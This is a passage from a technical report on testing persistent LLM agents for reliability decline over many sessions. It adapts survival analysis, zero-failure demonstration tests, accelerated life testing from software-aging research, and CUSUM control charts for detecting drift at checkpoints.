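The experiments prove that the assumption can fail, but it may still hold for METR's tasks, because both models are small and arithmetic chains are far from agent work. Benchmark designers could test this by checking whether each attempt is still correct at a fixed point and by building short and long tasks with identical beginnings.

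### Progress through a task and age in sessions

None of these estimates is a basis for a persistent agent's reset schedule, because they measure progress from the start of each task, in the minutes a person would need. An agent's age is the number of sessions since its last reset. It does not depend on task length, since an agent may attempt an eight-hour task in its first session.

METR normally runs each task six times independently and carries no memory between runs, so every agent in its data starts each task at age zero. METR also explains that solving 1,000 one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. A persistent agent's work often resembles those 1,000 problems, except that its memory of earlier problems may affect how it handles later ones.

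An agent's hazard rate can fall over the course of a task but rise with the agent's age. The agent might become less likely to fail once it has understood a task, but more likely to misunderstand new tasks as its notes fill with outdated facts. For each failure, a test should therefore record both the agent's age and how far into the task it was.

### A design for measuring failure by age

A survival experiment in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) is a partial precedent. The researchers gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. They ran 84,540 episodes with eight models and recorded the step at which each agent took the small reward. About 82% never took it. The experiment measured age in steps within one episode, but the same statistical methods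 work when age is measured in sessions.

The design proposed here starts with 100 copies of one agent, all with the same model version, prompts, tools and initial memory. Each copy serves its own simulated user. Between ordinary sessions, the tester gives each copy scored tasks from a common pool, shuffled separately for each one so that later tasks are no harder on average than earlier ones. The scored tasks have to stand alone, because shuffling would break tasks that build on one another.

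Copies should also start on different dates. If they all started on the same day and the provider changed the model two weeks later, the change would reach every copy at about the same age, and its effect would look like aging. Sessions should involve similar amounts of work at every age, because if later sessions were longer, the hazard rate per session would rise even without aging.

For each range of ages, the hazard is the number of copies that fail for the first time divided by the number that had not failed before. The tester has to define a failure in advance. Suppose the results are as follows:

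| Sessions | Copies with no earlier failure | First failures | Chance of failing in this range | Same calculation without the 40 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 25% |
| 11–20 | 85 | 15 | 18% | 33% |
| 21–30 | 70 | 15 | 21% | 50% |
| 31–40 | 55 | 15 | 27% | 100% |

The number of failures is the same in every range, but the hazard nearly doubles because fewer copies remain. The 40 copies that reach session 40 without failing are censored, so the tester knows only that their first failure would have come later. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) stresses that an analysis must not discard such cases. Leaving them out here would make the agent appear certain to fail by session 40.

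Copies that stop early for unrelated reasons, such as a server outage, also count as data up to the session in which they stopped. But a tester who stops copies because they seem to be getting worse will underestimate the hazard, since those copies were probably about to fail.

The share of copies without a failure is 85% after 10 sessions and 40% after 40, which gives a rough estimate of the Weibull shape:

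k ≈ ln(ln 0.40 / ln 0.85) / ln(40/10) ≈ 1.25

The 12-point rise from the first range to the last suggests that the failure rate increases with age, but it isn't conclusive because its margin of error is about 14 points, even with 60 failures.

Differences between users can hide aging, just as differences between tasks did in METR's data. Copies with demanding users tend to fail early, so the copies that reach later ages tend to have easier users, which makes the hazard at those ages look lower. Giving each user's history to several copies helps to measure this effect, just as running a task repeatedly does.

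The tester can also keep every copy running after its first failure and calculate the failure rate at each age across all copies. The easy and hard tasks in the earlier example could instead be easy and demanding users, with sessions in place of hours. If a failure did not affect later sessions, the overall rate would then rise from 25.5% to 31%, 36.5% and 42%. The apparent hazard of a first failure would still fall from 25.5% to 8.6%. In practice a failure may well affect later sessions, for example if the agent writes its mistake into memory. Both figures are therefore worth reporting, the hazard of a first failure for an operator who resets the agent whenever it fails and the overall rate for one who may not notice.

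A regression can take account of known differences as well. Bogdanov and colleagues used

ln(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + effects of the model and test conditions,

where h is the chance of failing at step t, given no earlier failure, and α_t is a separate term for each step. In a test of persistent agents, t would be a range of ages, and the other terms would describe the task and the user.

Estimating a separate term for each age is safer than starting with a Weibull curve, because an agent's hazard may change direction over time. In the 400-step experiment described earlier, all four models improved at first and then declined. A new personal planner could make many mistakes until it knows its user, work well for months, and then fail more often as its notes go out of date. A single value of k fitted to that whole period might be close to 1, which would suggest that resets make no difference.

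## Deciding how long to test

An estimate of the failure rate covers only the ages the test reached. Since that rate can change direction as an agent ages, a tester who has watched copies for 40 sessions can't tell what will happen at session 60. Each test run therefore has to continue at least to the greatest age the operator will allow in use.

The operator therefore has to choose the test length and the reset interval together. Someone who wants to reset a planner every 50 sessions needs test runs of 50 sessions. Someone who can test for only 30 sessions can still deploy the planner but has to reset it by session 30. The Patriot crews had no such limit, only a warning about "very long run times". An agent's limit should be a definite number of sessions, which the harness can count and enforce.

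Some resets keep part of the state, such as a coding agent's files, so the agent does not return to age zero and the test has to run through several resets. If the hazard rate falls with age, scheduled resets do harm, so the test has to cover the agent's whole planned working life.

### How many runs without a failure

Engineers often use a zero-failure test, in which they run several copies of a product for a set time and pass it only if none fails. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021) gives a formula for the number of copies, based on the Weibull survival curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

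Let T be the permitted age, R the required chance of reaching it without a failure, and m the length of each run as a multiple of T. A run m times as long makes the term (t/s)^k larger by a factor of m^k, so

S(mT) = S(T)^(m^k)

If an agent's reliability at age T is exactly R, then n independent runs all succeed with probability R^(n × m^k). The tester wants an agent this poor or worse to pass by luck with a probability of at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. Solving for n gives

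n = ln(1 − C) / (m^k × ln R),

rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose the operator wants 98% reliability with 90% confidence. If each run lasts exactly as long as the permitted age, the test needs 114 runs without a failure. If each run lasts four times as long, the test needs 8 runs without a failure when k is 2, and 29 when k is 1. The table gives the numbers for other cases.

| Length of each run, as a multiple of the permitted age | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
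|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 228 | 456 | 1,824 | 7,295 |
| 0.5 | 162 | 228 | 456 | 912 |
| 1 | 114 | 114 | 114 | 114 |
| 2 | 81 | 57 | 29 | 15 |
| 4 | 57 | 29 | 8 | 2 |

With a limit of 50 sessions, 114 full-length runs take 5,700 sessions. Requiring 98% reliability over 50 sessions allows only about one failure in 2,500 sessions, which is a strict standard suited to rare and serious failures, such as sending a user's private data to a stranger. If every wrong answer counted as a failure, the agents in AgingBench would almost certainly fail the test within the first few runs. For less serious faults, the operator can accept lower reliability. At 90% confidence, showing 90% reliability takes 22 runs, and showing 99% takes 230.

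Good agents often fail zero-failure tests. An agent with a true reliability of 99% has half the permitted failure rate, but it would get through all 114 runs only 32% of the time. It would need a reliability of about 99.4% to have an even chance of passing. Allowing one failure and increasing the number of runs to 194 makes the test fairer. An agent with 99.5% reliability would then pass about 75% of the time, compared with 56% in the zero-failure test.

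The tester has to choose the agent's settings and define a failure before the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out that choosing settings after seeing the results can make a program that sorts cases into two classes look more reliable than it is. Repeating the test has a similar effect. If a team changes the prompt after each failed test and tries again, an agent that stays 98% reliable despite the changes has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three tests.

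The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If all 114 copies serve the same simulated user, one unusual request may cause most of them to fail, or they may all pass because that user never makes such a request. The copies need different histories, drawn from the range of users the agent will serve.

### The cost of a wrong k

When each run lasts as long as the permitted age, the required number of runs is the same for every k. The calculation does not need the Weibull curve, because the tester only counts how many copies reach that age without failing. It therefore also works for a planner that makes many mistakes at first, improves for months and then gets worse. Full-length runs are the safest choice for persistent agents because testers have little basis for assuming a particular k.

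Longer runs can reduce the number of copies needed, but the result depends on k. Suppose a tester assumes that k is 2, completes eight 200-session runs without a failure, and claims 98% reliability at 50 sessions with 90% confidence. If k is really 1, the confidence in that claim is only 48%. At 90% confidence, the tester could claim only 93% reliability, which allows more than three times as many failures.

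*The Effect of Shape Parameters in Designing Reliability Qualification Test* (Kwon, 2011) derives a rule for choosing k when its value is uncertain. If the runs are longer than the required life, the tester should assume the smallest plausible k, and if they are shorter, the largest. In one example, k for a machine part is between 1.2 and 1.8, and the runs are about 1.9 times the required life. A test designed for 90% confidence with k = 1.2 gives 93.9% if k is actually 1.5, so the confidence is higher than the target.

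For an agent whose k might be anywhere from 1 to 2, Kwon's rule gives 29 runs of 200 sessions, or 5,800 sessions in all. That is slightly more than the 5,700 needed for full-length runs at the 50-session limit. If k could be as low as 0.5, the longer runs would take 11,400 sessions. Running each copy for longer saves work only if the tester already has good evidence that the hazard rate rises, but it also shows what happens if an operator misses a reset.

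*Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) gives k a probability distribution instead of a single value. In a simple version, the tester considers k = 1 and k = 2 equally likely. For an agent with 98% reliability to have less than a 10% chance of passing, averaged over the two values, the tester needs 21 runs of 200 sessions. The number of runs depends on the odds given to each value, and there is little data on persistent agents to base them on.

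### Why short runs do not add up

Many short runs save time because a tester can do them all at once and have the results within a day. ASTM notes that if the hazard rate is constant, the tester can divide the total test time among copies in any way, so 228 runs of 25 sessions are as good as 114 runs of 50.

If the hazard rate rises, short runs miss the ages at which most failures happen. With k = 2, the tester would need 456 runs of 25 sessions, or twice as many sessions in total. The number of runs grows quickly with k. For one 90% reliability requirement that allows one failure, ASTM lists 75 half-length runs for k = 1, 1,182 for k = 5 and 37,805 for k = 10.

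A test can also combine runs of different lengths. If none of them fails, a run that lasts m times the permitted age counts as m^k full-length runs. For example, 100 runs that each last a quarter of the permitted age count as 25 full-length runs if k is 1, about 6 if k is 2 and fewer than 2 if k is 3.

Some failures cannot happen before a system reaches a certain age. The leaking server described earlier is one example, and a memory limit can have the same effect in an agent. The AgingBench summary that lost the skincare brand VelvetEssence still contained it at session 30, so a tester could repeat the first 25 sessions many times and probably never see the loss.

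Testers can still use short runs to find early failures quickly, such as the rise in attack success that Zhao and colleagues saw soon after their agents began to learn. A tester can start with a few short runs and fix any failures they reveal before starting long ones.

### Speeding up the aging of a web server

Manufacturers face the same problem with products that last for years, and they often solve it by making the product age faster. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a washing machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week, but only about ten months at 112 loads a week. This method works only if the bearing lasts for the same number of loads at both rates. A toaster, for instance, needs time to cool between uses, or the heat will shorten its life. Some copier parts, by contrast, last for more copies when the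 machine prints faster.

Manufacturers can also test a product at several high levels of a stress such as heat or voltage. They fit a curve that relates the stress to the product's lifetime and extend it back to the level in normal use.

*Using accelerated life tests to estimate time to software aging failure* (Matias, Trivedi and Maciel, 2010) applied this method to a version of the Apache web server, and *Accelerated Life Testing (ALT) Applied to Software Systems* (Trivedi, 2021) gives the details. The server leaked memory when it generated web pages on request, and larger pages made the aging worse. The researchers chose three page sizes, all larger than normal, and ran the server seven times at each. They counted a run as failed when the server process grew beyond 100 megabytes.

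A Weibull curve fitted the failure times best at all three sizes. The typical life fell from about 9,300 requests at the smallest of them to 2,300 at the largest. To relate life to page size, the researchers used an inverse power law,

L(s) = 1 / (v × s^w),

where L is the typical life, s is the stress (here the page size), and v and w are numbers estimated from the data. They found a w of about 2, so doubling the page size cut the server's life to roughly a quarter.

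The fitted model predicted that the server would last an average of about 36,500 requests with normal pages. When the researchers ran it with normal pages, the average was about 34,400, only 6% lower. The 21 accelerated runs took 105,600 requests in total, while 21 runs at the normal page size would have taken about 721,500, about seven times as many.

The combined estimate of k was 19, which means nearly all failures happened at about the same age. Short runs would have been useless for this server, because a tester would have needed more than 50 million runs of half the required length to show 98% reliability with 90% confidence.

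### Measuring wear before anything fails

An accelerated life test has to continue until copies fail. An accelerated degradation test instead measures a sign of wear, such as memory use, and predicts when that measurement will reach the level that counts as failure. Escobar and Meeker describe such a test on light-emitting diodes. A diode counted as failed when its brightness fell to 60% of the original level, and none had failed by the end of the test. The engineers fitted a line to each diode's measurements, calculated when it would reach 60%, and analyzed the predicted times as if they were observed failure times.

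Matias, Barbetta and colleagues (2010), in *Accelerated degradation tests applied to software aging experiments*, used this approach on a web server and reduced the experimental time by a factor of about 685. They first ran experiments to find the "aging factors", the parts of the workload that caused the aging. They then measured how fast the server degraded at several stress levels and estimated how long it would last in normal use. A degradation test also saves time by stopping before the server fails, so the workload was not necessarily 685 times as heavy.

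A degradation test requires a measure that changes steadily and has a known point of failure, such as memory use on a leaking server. For an agent, a tester could track the share of questions about planted facts that it still answers correctly. But no score is an obvious point of failure, because the agent may lose several facts nobody needs and then one that matters. The measure may also change suddenly. In AgingBench's 200-session runs, Naive RAG's accuracy on changing facts was almost the same with 10 versions as with 6. A straight line through those two points would predict about 94% accuracy at 20 versions, but measured accuracy was 53%.

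In *Software Rejuvenation Scheduling Using Accelerated Life Testing*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2014) used tests lasting less than an hour to estimate how long software would run in normal use before failing. They added artificial memory leaks, roughly 3,800 to 12,000 times as fast as normal, to an online bookstore, which then failed within 12 to 44 minutes. From 28 such runs, they estimated an average life of 88 days in normal use, with a 90% interval of 62 to 125 days. They assumed that leaks were the only important cause of aging and checked their estimate with a simulation that made the same assumption. Neither the estimate nor the simulation would reveal a different fault that took two months to appear.

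Escobar and Meeker cite the reliability engineer R. A. Evans, who considered acceleration factors of 10 reasonable but warned that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination". The sevenfold result on the web server is more convincing than the bookstore estimate because the researchers compared it with real failures in normal use.

### What to speed up in an agent

Engineers know from experience how heat and voltage affect many materials. Software has no such standard stresses, as Zhao, Jin and colleagues also noted in an earlier paper, *Injecting Memory Leaks to Accelerate Software Failures*. A tester has to find out by experiment what makes a given program age. The same is true of agents, but AgingBench offers some candidate stresses. Its generator can separately vary the length of the history, the number of rival facts, how many times a value changes, and how many facts an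 answer depends on. It can produce timelines of up to about 240 sessions.

The table lists proposed ways to accelerate an agent's aging. No study described here has used them to predict how long an agent will last in normal use.

| Change | What it speeds up | What it may miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Run sessions back to back | Aging that depends on the number of sessions | Facts that go out of date with time, and scheduled cleanups |
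| Put more facts and events in each session | Filling of the memory | Damage from repeated rewriting, if the agent updates its memory only once per session |
| Start with a preloaded memory | Interference and outdated entries | Errors the agent would have made while writing that memory itself |
| Add more facts about other people | Interference | Normal use, if real users mention far fewer people |
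| Change the same facts more often | Revision errors | Normal use, if the versions outnumber what one search returns |

Running sessions back to back is the simplest method and resembles the washing machine test. A simulated user can go through 50 daily sessions in an afternoon. The tester should give the agent a simulated clock, so that "next Tuesday" refers to the right date and any nightly cleanup runs between sessions. Some aging still depends on calendar time, because a user may change jobs while the planner is idle, so the simulated user's life has to change as much between sessions as a real user's would.

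Preloading saves the most time, since a copy can start its first test session with 100 sessions of history. But a memory written in one batch would have hidden the damage in Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiment, which came from updating the lessons after each puzzle. It is safer to save the memories of copies that have actually run through 100 sessions and reuse them in later tests. These memories show only how the version of the agent that wrote them ages, so the tester has to create new ones if the operator changes the model that writes the memory.

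A single test can speed up one kind of aging and leave another unchanged. A 50-session AgingBench timeline includes 24 coworking spaces. If a real user changed a remembered detail every 20 sessions, going through that many would take about 480 sessions, so for revision errors the test is about ten times as fast as normal use. But an agent that rewrites its summary after each session rewrites it only 50 times during the test, so damage from rewriting may build up hardly any faster than in normal use. Multiplying every failure time by ten would make the agent look much more durable than it is.

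Escobar and Meeker give the same warning about products that can fail in several ways, because accelerated testing may speed up each kind of failure by a different amount. A tester should therefore record the cause of each failure and estimate a separate acceleration factor for each cause. If a copy's life in sessions halves whenever the rate of changes doubles, the exponent w in the inverse power law is 1, and the total number of changes determines how long the copy lasts. The operator could then set the reset limit in changes instead of sessions. If w is far from 1, the rate also matters, and the tester has to measure it in real use before extrapolating.

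Results from one memory system may not apply to another. Zhu and colleagues found that extra revisions sharply reduced Naive RAG's accuracy but had little effect on the notebook that the model itself edits. Adding revisions to a test would therefore age the first system faster but might barely affect the second.

More stress does not always cause more errors, either. Zhu and colleagues varied how many linked facts an answer depended on. For example, a question about a user's bank might first require finding the user's budget app. Naive RAG's accuracy dropped when the answer needed a second link but then leveled off, so adding a third or fourth link would complicate the test without making the agent age faster.

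### The same failures as in slow use

An accelerated test is valid only if it produces the failures that would occur in normal use. Escobar and Meeker put this first in their guidelines, and in another of its guides ASTM calls the assumption "crucial to the validity of the final estimate". In the test of light-emitting diodes, the highest combination of heat and current caused a new kind of failure. The engineers at first included those results and got physically impossible estimates of lifetime in normal use, then left the results out.

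AgingBench's results show how the same thing could happen with an agent. Suppose a tester has measured Naive RAG only on facts with 20 and 30 versions, where it answered wrongly 47% and 68% of the time. A power law through those two points predicts error rates of about 25% for 10 versions and 16% for 6. The measured rates were 4% and 3%. As well as speeding up the errors of normal use, the extra revisions added a new cause of error, because one search could no longer return every version. An operator who relied on the prediction, and whose users rarely change anything more than ten times, would reset the agent far too often.

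Accelerating a test can also hide failures. A tester who fills each session with facts leaves little room for ordinary conversation, in which the user might correct the agent or reward a bad habit. A refund apparently changed the behavior of Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent. That refund came from an interaction with a customer, and adding more names and numbers to the agent's memory would not have made such an event more likely.

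Tests under extreme conditions can be useful even when testers don't extrapolate from the results to normal use. Escobar and Meeker distinguish tests that estimate a product's life from tests that look for weaknesses, and engineers also call the second kind "elephant tests". When a product fails an elephant test, engineers find the cause and decide whether the same failure could occur in normal use. Escobar and Meeker mention a company that spent a great deal to remove a fault that would never have occurred outside the test. A tester might give an agent a memory with 1,000 rival facts to find out what breaks first, but should not use the result to estimate how many sessions the agent will last.

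### Comparing with full-length runs

The most direct check is to run some copies at the normal pace up to the permitted age, as the researchers did with the web server. For an agent with a 50-session limit, one plan could use three groups of accelerated copies, whose users change remembered details two, four and eight times as often as real users do. A fourth group runs for 50 sessions at the normal rate. All the copies use the same model, prompts and tools.

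Before looking at the fourth group's results, the tester uses the other three groups to predict how many copies in the fourth will fail and why. The prediction is unreliable if the accelerated and normal copies fail for different reasons, even if the totals agree. For example, the accelerated copies might mostly give outdated values while the normal ones mostly lose facts from their summaries.

The tester can also compare the Weibull shape k across the accelerated groups. If acceleration only shortens the time scale, k should be about the same in each. In the bookstore experiment, Zhao, Jin and colleagues estimated values from 14 to 28, but with only seven runs per level, the intervals were wide enough to be consistent with a single value. A clear difference in k is a reason to doubt the extrapolation, though similar values do not prove that the failures have the same cause.

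A few full-length runs can reveal only large errors in the prediction. If 30% of copies fail by session 50, five runs will all succeed 17% of the time. The tester can learn more by asking the copies the same questions at regular intervals and comparing their scores with those of accelerated copies that have gone through the same number of changes. Each run then provides many measurements instead of a single pass or failure. The full-length runs also count toward the 114 needed for the zero-failure test if they meet its conditions.

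If the groups' results don't agree, the tester can drop the fastest group, as the engineers did with the diodes, and make a new prediction from the others. Checking that prediction requires a new set of full-length runs, because the tester has already seen the results of the first set. If the slower groups' results also don't match normal use, the operator should either pay for enough full-length runs or set a shorter limit that the available runs can cover.

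## Detecting drift during a long test

To find out when an agent changed during a long test, the tester has to check it along the way. At each checkpoint, the tester saves the agent's state and gives the agent the same probes, a fixed set of questions and tasks. Even a stable agent's scores vary a little, so the tester also needs a rule for deciding when a lower score means lasting drift.

### What to measure at each checkpoint

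This proposed panel for a personal planner covers the kinds of change described earlier.

| Measure | Example of a probe | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | "Email my gym to pause my membership" | Whether the email goes to the right gym |
| Changed values | "Book my usual coworking space for Friday" | Whether the agent picks the current space, an earlier one or someone else's |
| Refusals | A harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it | Whether the agent refuses each |
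| Tool choices | A task whose tool has a quick and a thorough setting | The tool, its settings and the order of calls |
| Instructions | A purchase, under a standing rule to ask before spending over $50 | Whether the agent asks |
| Cost | All of the above | Tokens, tool calls and time |

Recall probes should be phrased as tasks throughout the test, because direct questions are easier than the requests users usually make. Zhu and colleagues found this difference from the earliest sessions, so switching from questions to tasks partway through would produce a decline caused only by the wording.

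The test needs the harmless requests because, without them, an agent that refuses everything would look perfectly safe. For tool choices, a program can compare two actions field by field. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for finding harmful memories, compares the tool, its arguments and the order of calls, and ignores formatting.

The panel should include instruction following and cost, partly because of findings from *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark built from long coding sessions. In chats without tools, a long earlier session made models break output format rules and write longer replies. The main results come from one representative session, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

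An agent that has settled on a wrong value can repeat it very consistently, so checking whether its answers agree with one another is no substitute for an answer key. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested GPT-4o-mini in 100-turn conversations that required it to track changing quantities. Accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty, while the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

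### Saved copies and fixed conditions

Probes should go to a saved copy of the agent, as in the comparison of aged and fresh copies, so that they do not change what the agent being tested remembers. For example, a question about the user's gym could keep the gym's name in a summary that would otherwise have dropped it.

Each probe needs a new copy of the agent with its own files and a simulated email account, so that actions such as pausing a gym membership have no real effect. The copy's clock should show the date of the checkpoint.

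The probes and the grader have to stay the same throughout the test. In *ContextEcho*, the measured size of the drift depended on which language model judged the replies. In *VIGIL*, Cruz found that GPT-4o inflated its ratings of its own work by 1.05 points. A program that checks for the right name or setting avoids this problem. If only a language model can judge the replies, the tester should save them all and have a single version of the model grade them at the end.

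Providers sometimes update a model during a test. To catch this, the tester can give the probes that need no history to a fresh copy of the agent at every checkpoint. A lasting change in the fresh copy's scores suggests that the model, the tools or the grader has changed.

### Trends without aging

Software aging researchers first looked for trends in resource use. Garg, van Moorsel and colleagues (1998), in *A Methodology for Detection and Estimation of Software Aging*, recorded resource use on Unix workstations every 15 minutes for 53 days. They tested six resources on each of three machines, and all 18 series had a statistically significant trend in the direction of aging. Yet none of the three machines failed during that time. On one, a table of open files was growing so slowly that it would have taken about 14 years to fill.

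The researchers used a version of the Mann-Kendall test, which compares every pair of readings:

S = (pairs in which the later reading is higher) − (pairs in which it is lower)

Ten checkpoints give 45 pairs. If S is far from zero, the readings probably did not just vary around a constant level, but S does not show why.

In *Analysis of Software Aging in a Web Server*, Grottke, Li and colleagues overloaded an Apache server for 25 days. Its response time increased by 0.06 milliseconds per hour, as expected from aging, but its free memory also increased, whereas a leak would have reduced it. Free memory probably increased because the overloaded server had almost none from the start, and the operating system then freed some by moving idle programs to disk.

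Every Sunday at about 4 a.m., a routine that archived the same server's logs also replaced its worker processes, a hidden restart that released any memory they had leaked. An agent's nightly memory cleanup could hide aging in a similar way, so the tester should record when it runs.

Trend tests are less reliable on short runs. Machida, Andrzejak and colleagues (2013), in *On the Effectiveness of Mann-Kendall Test for Detection of Software Aging*, ran a program with and without artificial memory leaks. When they used only the latest 40 readings, about six minutes of data, the test often reported a trend when there was no leak and missed leaks that were present. Using all the data helped, but the test then took about 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) to become reliable, and it still gave many false alarms under a heavy workload. The choice of measurement also mattered, because the whole machine's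 free memory showed a trend almost all the time, whether or not the program leaked.

An agent's costs pose the same problem. If its prompts include more and more stored text, it will use more tokens per task even when it works as well as ever.

### A stable run as the baseline

Matias, Andrzejak and colleagues (2014), in *A Systematic Differential Analysis for Fast and Robust Detection of Software Aging*, ask instead whether a program uses more memory than a stable version of it would under the same workload. They first run a version that has already passed its tests and use the results to set an expected range. They then run the new version and calculate, for each reading f,

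divergence = (f − U)/(U − L),

where U and L are the upper and lower limits of the range. Readings below U count as zero. An alarm requires five readings in a row with a divergence of at least 0.5, so one brief spike is not enough.

In four-hour experiments, the researchers compared seven statistical methods for detecting artificial leaks. Under a light workload, the fastest method detected the slowest leak in about 16 minutes when the workload was steady and about an hour when it varied. The cumulative-sum chart, explained below, ranked first in eight of nine scenarios with a steady workload but only two of nine with a varying one.

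The baseline in these experiments was the same program without the leak, the best possible comparison. Matias, de Sena and colleagues (2016), in *Software Aging Detection Based on Differential Analysis*, later applied the method to three versions of a widely used application under a real workload.

A developer may have no earlier version of an agent that passed a long test to compare against. Using the agent's own first checkpoints instead is risky, because the agent may already be declining when they are taken. In Şenol's conversations, the accuracy of three models fell from about 60% to about 10% within 20 turns when the prompt included the whole conversation. The main detectors couldn't raise an alarm until they had 40 turns of data, after most of the decline. Current agents may not decline as quickly, since these were older models and even the hardest questions were too easy to test a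 newer one, Gemma 4 31B.

Şenol's comparison condition suggests a better baseline. In it, a program gave the models a short, correct summary of the current quantities instead of the conversation, and accuracy stayed high, falling only when the questions became harder. For a persistent agent, the copy with correct notes described earlier could serve as this baseline if the tester updates its notes before each checkpoint.

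### A worked cumulative-sum chart

A control chart raises an alarm when a measurement moves too far from its baseline. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, considers each score separately and usually has limits three standard errors from the baseline. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls, so that several slightly low scores in a row can also trigger an alarm. For a drop in accuracy, the sum at checkpoint i is

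C_i = max(0, C_(i−1) + (μ − x_i)/σ − k).

Here x_i is the new score, μ is the baseline and σ is the standard error. The chart subtracts the slack k each time to allow for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero, cannot go below it, and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit h.

Matias and colleagues set k to 0.5 and h to 4.77, which gives about one false alarm in 370 readings for a chart that detects both rises and falls. A chart that detects only drops would give about one in 740, according to a standard formula in Bourazas's *Statistical Process Control* lecture slides (2026).

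Suppose an agent normally gets 90% of 200 probes right. The standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.12 percentage points. The table shows eight hypothetical checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Score | Shortfall in standard errors | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 89.5% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 90.5% | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 88.5% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 86.5% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
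| 6 | 85.5% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 87.0% | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 86.0% | 1.9 | 5.3 |

No score is below 83.6%, the lower limit of a Shewhart chart, but the cumulative sum exceeds 4.77 at checkpoint 8. The sum was last zero at checkpoint 3, so the tester should look for the cause in the sessions soon after that checkpoint.

By the same formula, a lasting drop of one standard error, or about 2 points, triggers an alarm after about ten checkpoints on average, and a drop of about 4 points does so after about four. A 50-session AgingBench run has ten checkpoints, so it would often end before the chart flagged a 2-point drop. Testing after every session would give 50 readings. Using 900 probes would reduce the standard error to 1 point, and a 2-point drop would then trigger an alarm after about four checkpoints on average.

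Combining conversations from several copies of the agent also helps detect smaller drops in accuracy. Şenol simulated conversations with one question per turn and a starting accuracy of 80%. With a single conversation, the detectors reliably caught only drops of about 50 points within 33 turns. They caught drops of 20 points when six conversations were combined, and drops of 10 points when 18 were combined.

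The baseline has to be precise. If an agent with a steady accuracy of 90% happened to score 92% at the first checkpoint, and that score were used as the baseline, the agent would later seem to have lost 2 points, and the chart would probably raise a false alarm after about ten checkpoints. The tester should therefore average many baseline runs.

Those runs also show how much the scores actually vary. The standard error of 2.12 points applies if the agent has a 90% chance of getting each probe right. If it instead always gets 160 probes right and has an even chance on the other 40, its accuracy is still 90%, but the standard error is only 1.6 points.

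False alarms become more common if low scores tend to come in runs. This could happen if a simulated user spends several sessions planning a trip and the travel details temporarily crowd out other facts. Bourazas describes a chart designed to give one false alarm in 200 readings, which instead gives one in 38 when successive readings have a correlation of 0.5.

### Sudden and gradual change

*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, compares the charts by the average number of readings before an alarm. Its CUSUM detects changes in both directions and has a slack of 0.5 and a limit of 5, close to the settings above.

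| Lasting change, in standard errors | Shewhart | CUSUM | CUSUM with head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The CUSUM detects small changes much faster than the Shewhart chart but large ones slightly more slowly, so engineers often use both, according to the textbook. If an agent's behavior suddenly changed after one conversation, its reading could cross the Shewhart limit at the next checkpoint. Matias and colleagues also used a third chart, the exponentially weighted moving average, a compromise between the two. In their version, the newest reading makes up 10% of the average and the weight of older readings gradually shrinks.

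With a head start, the cumulative sum begins at half its limit instead of zero. Engineers use a head start after a repair in case the repair failed. It would also suit the beginning of an agent test, since the agents that Zhao and colleagues studied changed most in their early sessions.

When accuracy declines steadily, the alarm comes later than the table might suggest. If the agent in the worked example lost half a point per checkpoint, the CUSUM would raise an alarm after roughly eight checkpoints, when accuracy had already fallen 4 points.

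A baseline that moves with recent scores could miss such a decline. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) explains that moving baselines adjust to slow harmful changes, while fixed baselines raise alarms when agents legitimately learn. A fixed baseline is safer in a test because the tester can examine each alarm and find out whether the agent has become worse or merely different.

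### Watching many measures

Each additional measure adds false alarms. Six independent charts that each average one false alarm in 740 readings have a better than even chance of producing at least one over 100 checkpoints. Raising the limit h from 4.77 to about 6.5 brings the combined rate back to one in 740 checkpoints, but detecting a drop of one standard error then takes an average of about 13 checkpoints instead of ten.

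Combining all the measures into one index avoids the extra alarms but can hide a serious change. Rath counts drift as detectable when the twelve-part Agent Stability Index falls below 0.85. If all twelve parts had equal weight and started at 1, one could fall to zero and the index would still be 0.92. It is better to choose one or two main measures before the test and use the others to explain an alarm.

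Some failures need no chart. If the agent sends a user's private data to a stranger, the tester should investigate at once.

Rare failures need a different calculation, because the usual standard error is misleading when a rate is close to zero. Bourazas gives a CUSUM for counts. Suppose an agent is given 100 harmful requests at each checkpoint and normally carries out 1% of them, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 5%. The CUSUM adds the number carried out at each checkpoint and subtracts 2.5, so one or two failures at a time do not accumulate, but four or five do. The tester can set the alarm limit by simulating an agent that stays at 1%.

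### Monitoring agents in use

Real users' requests don't come with known correct answers, so monitors for deployed agents rely mostly on records of what the agents did. Cruz's VIGIL collects such records from a group of agents across sessions. It uses fixed rules to turn events into signals, gives the signals less weight over time, and looks for patterns in those that remain. In a test with 20 agents and seven episodes each, VIGIL detected a new kind of failure in the fourth episode. The three systems it was compared with never detected that failure.

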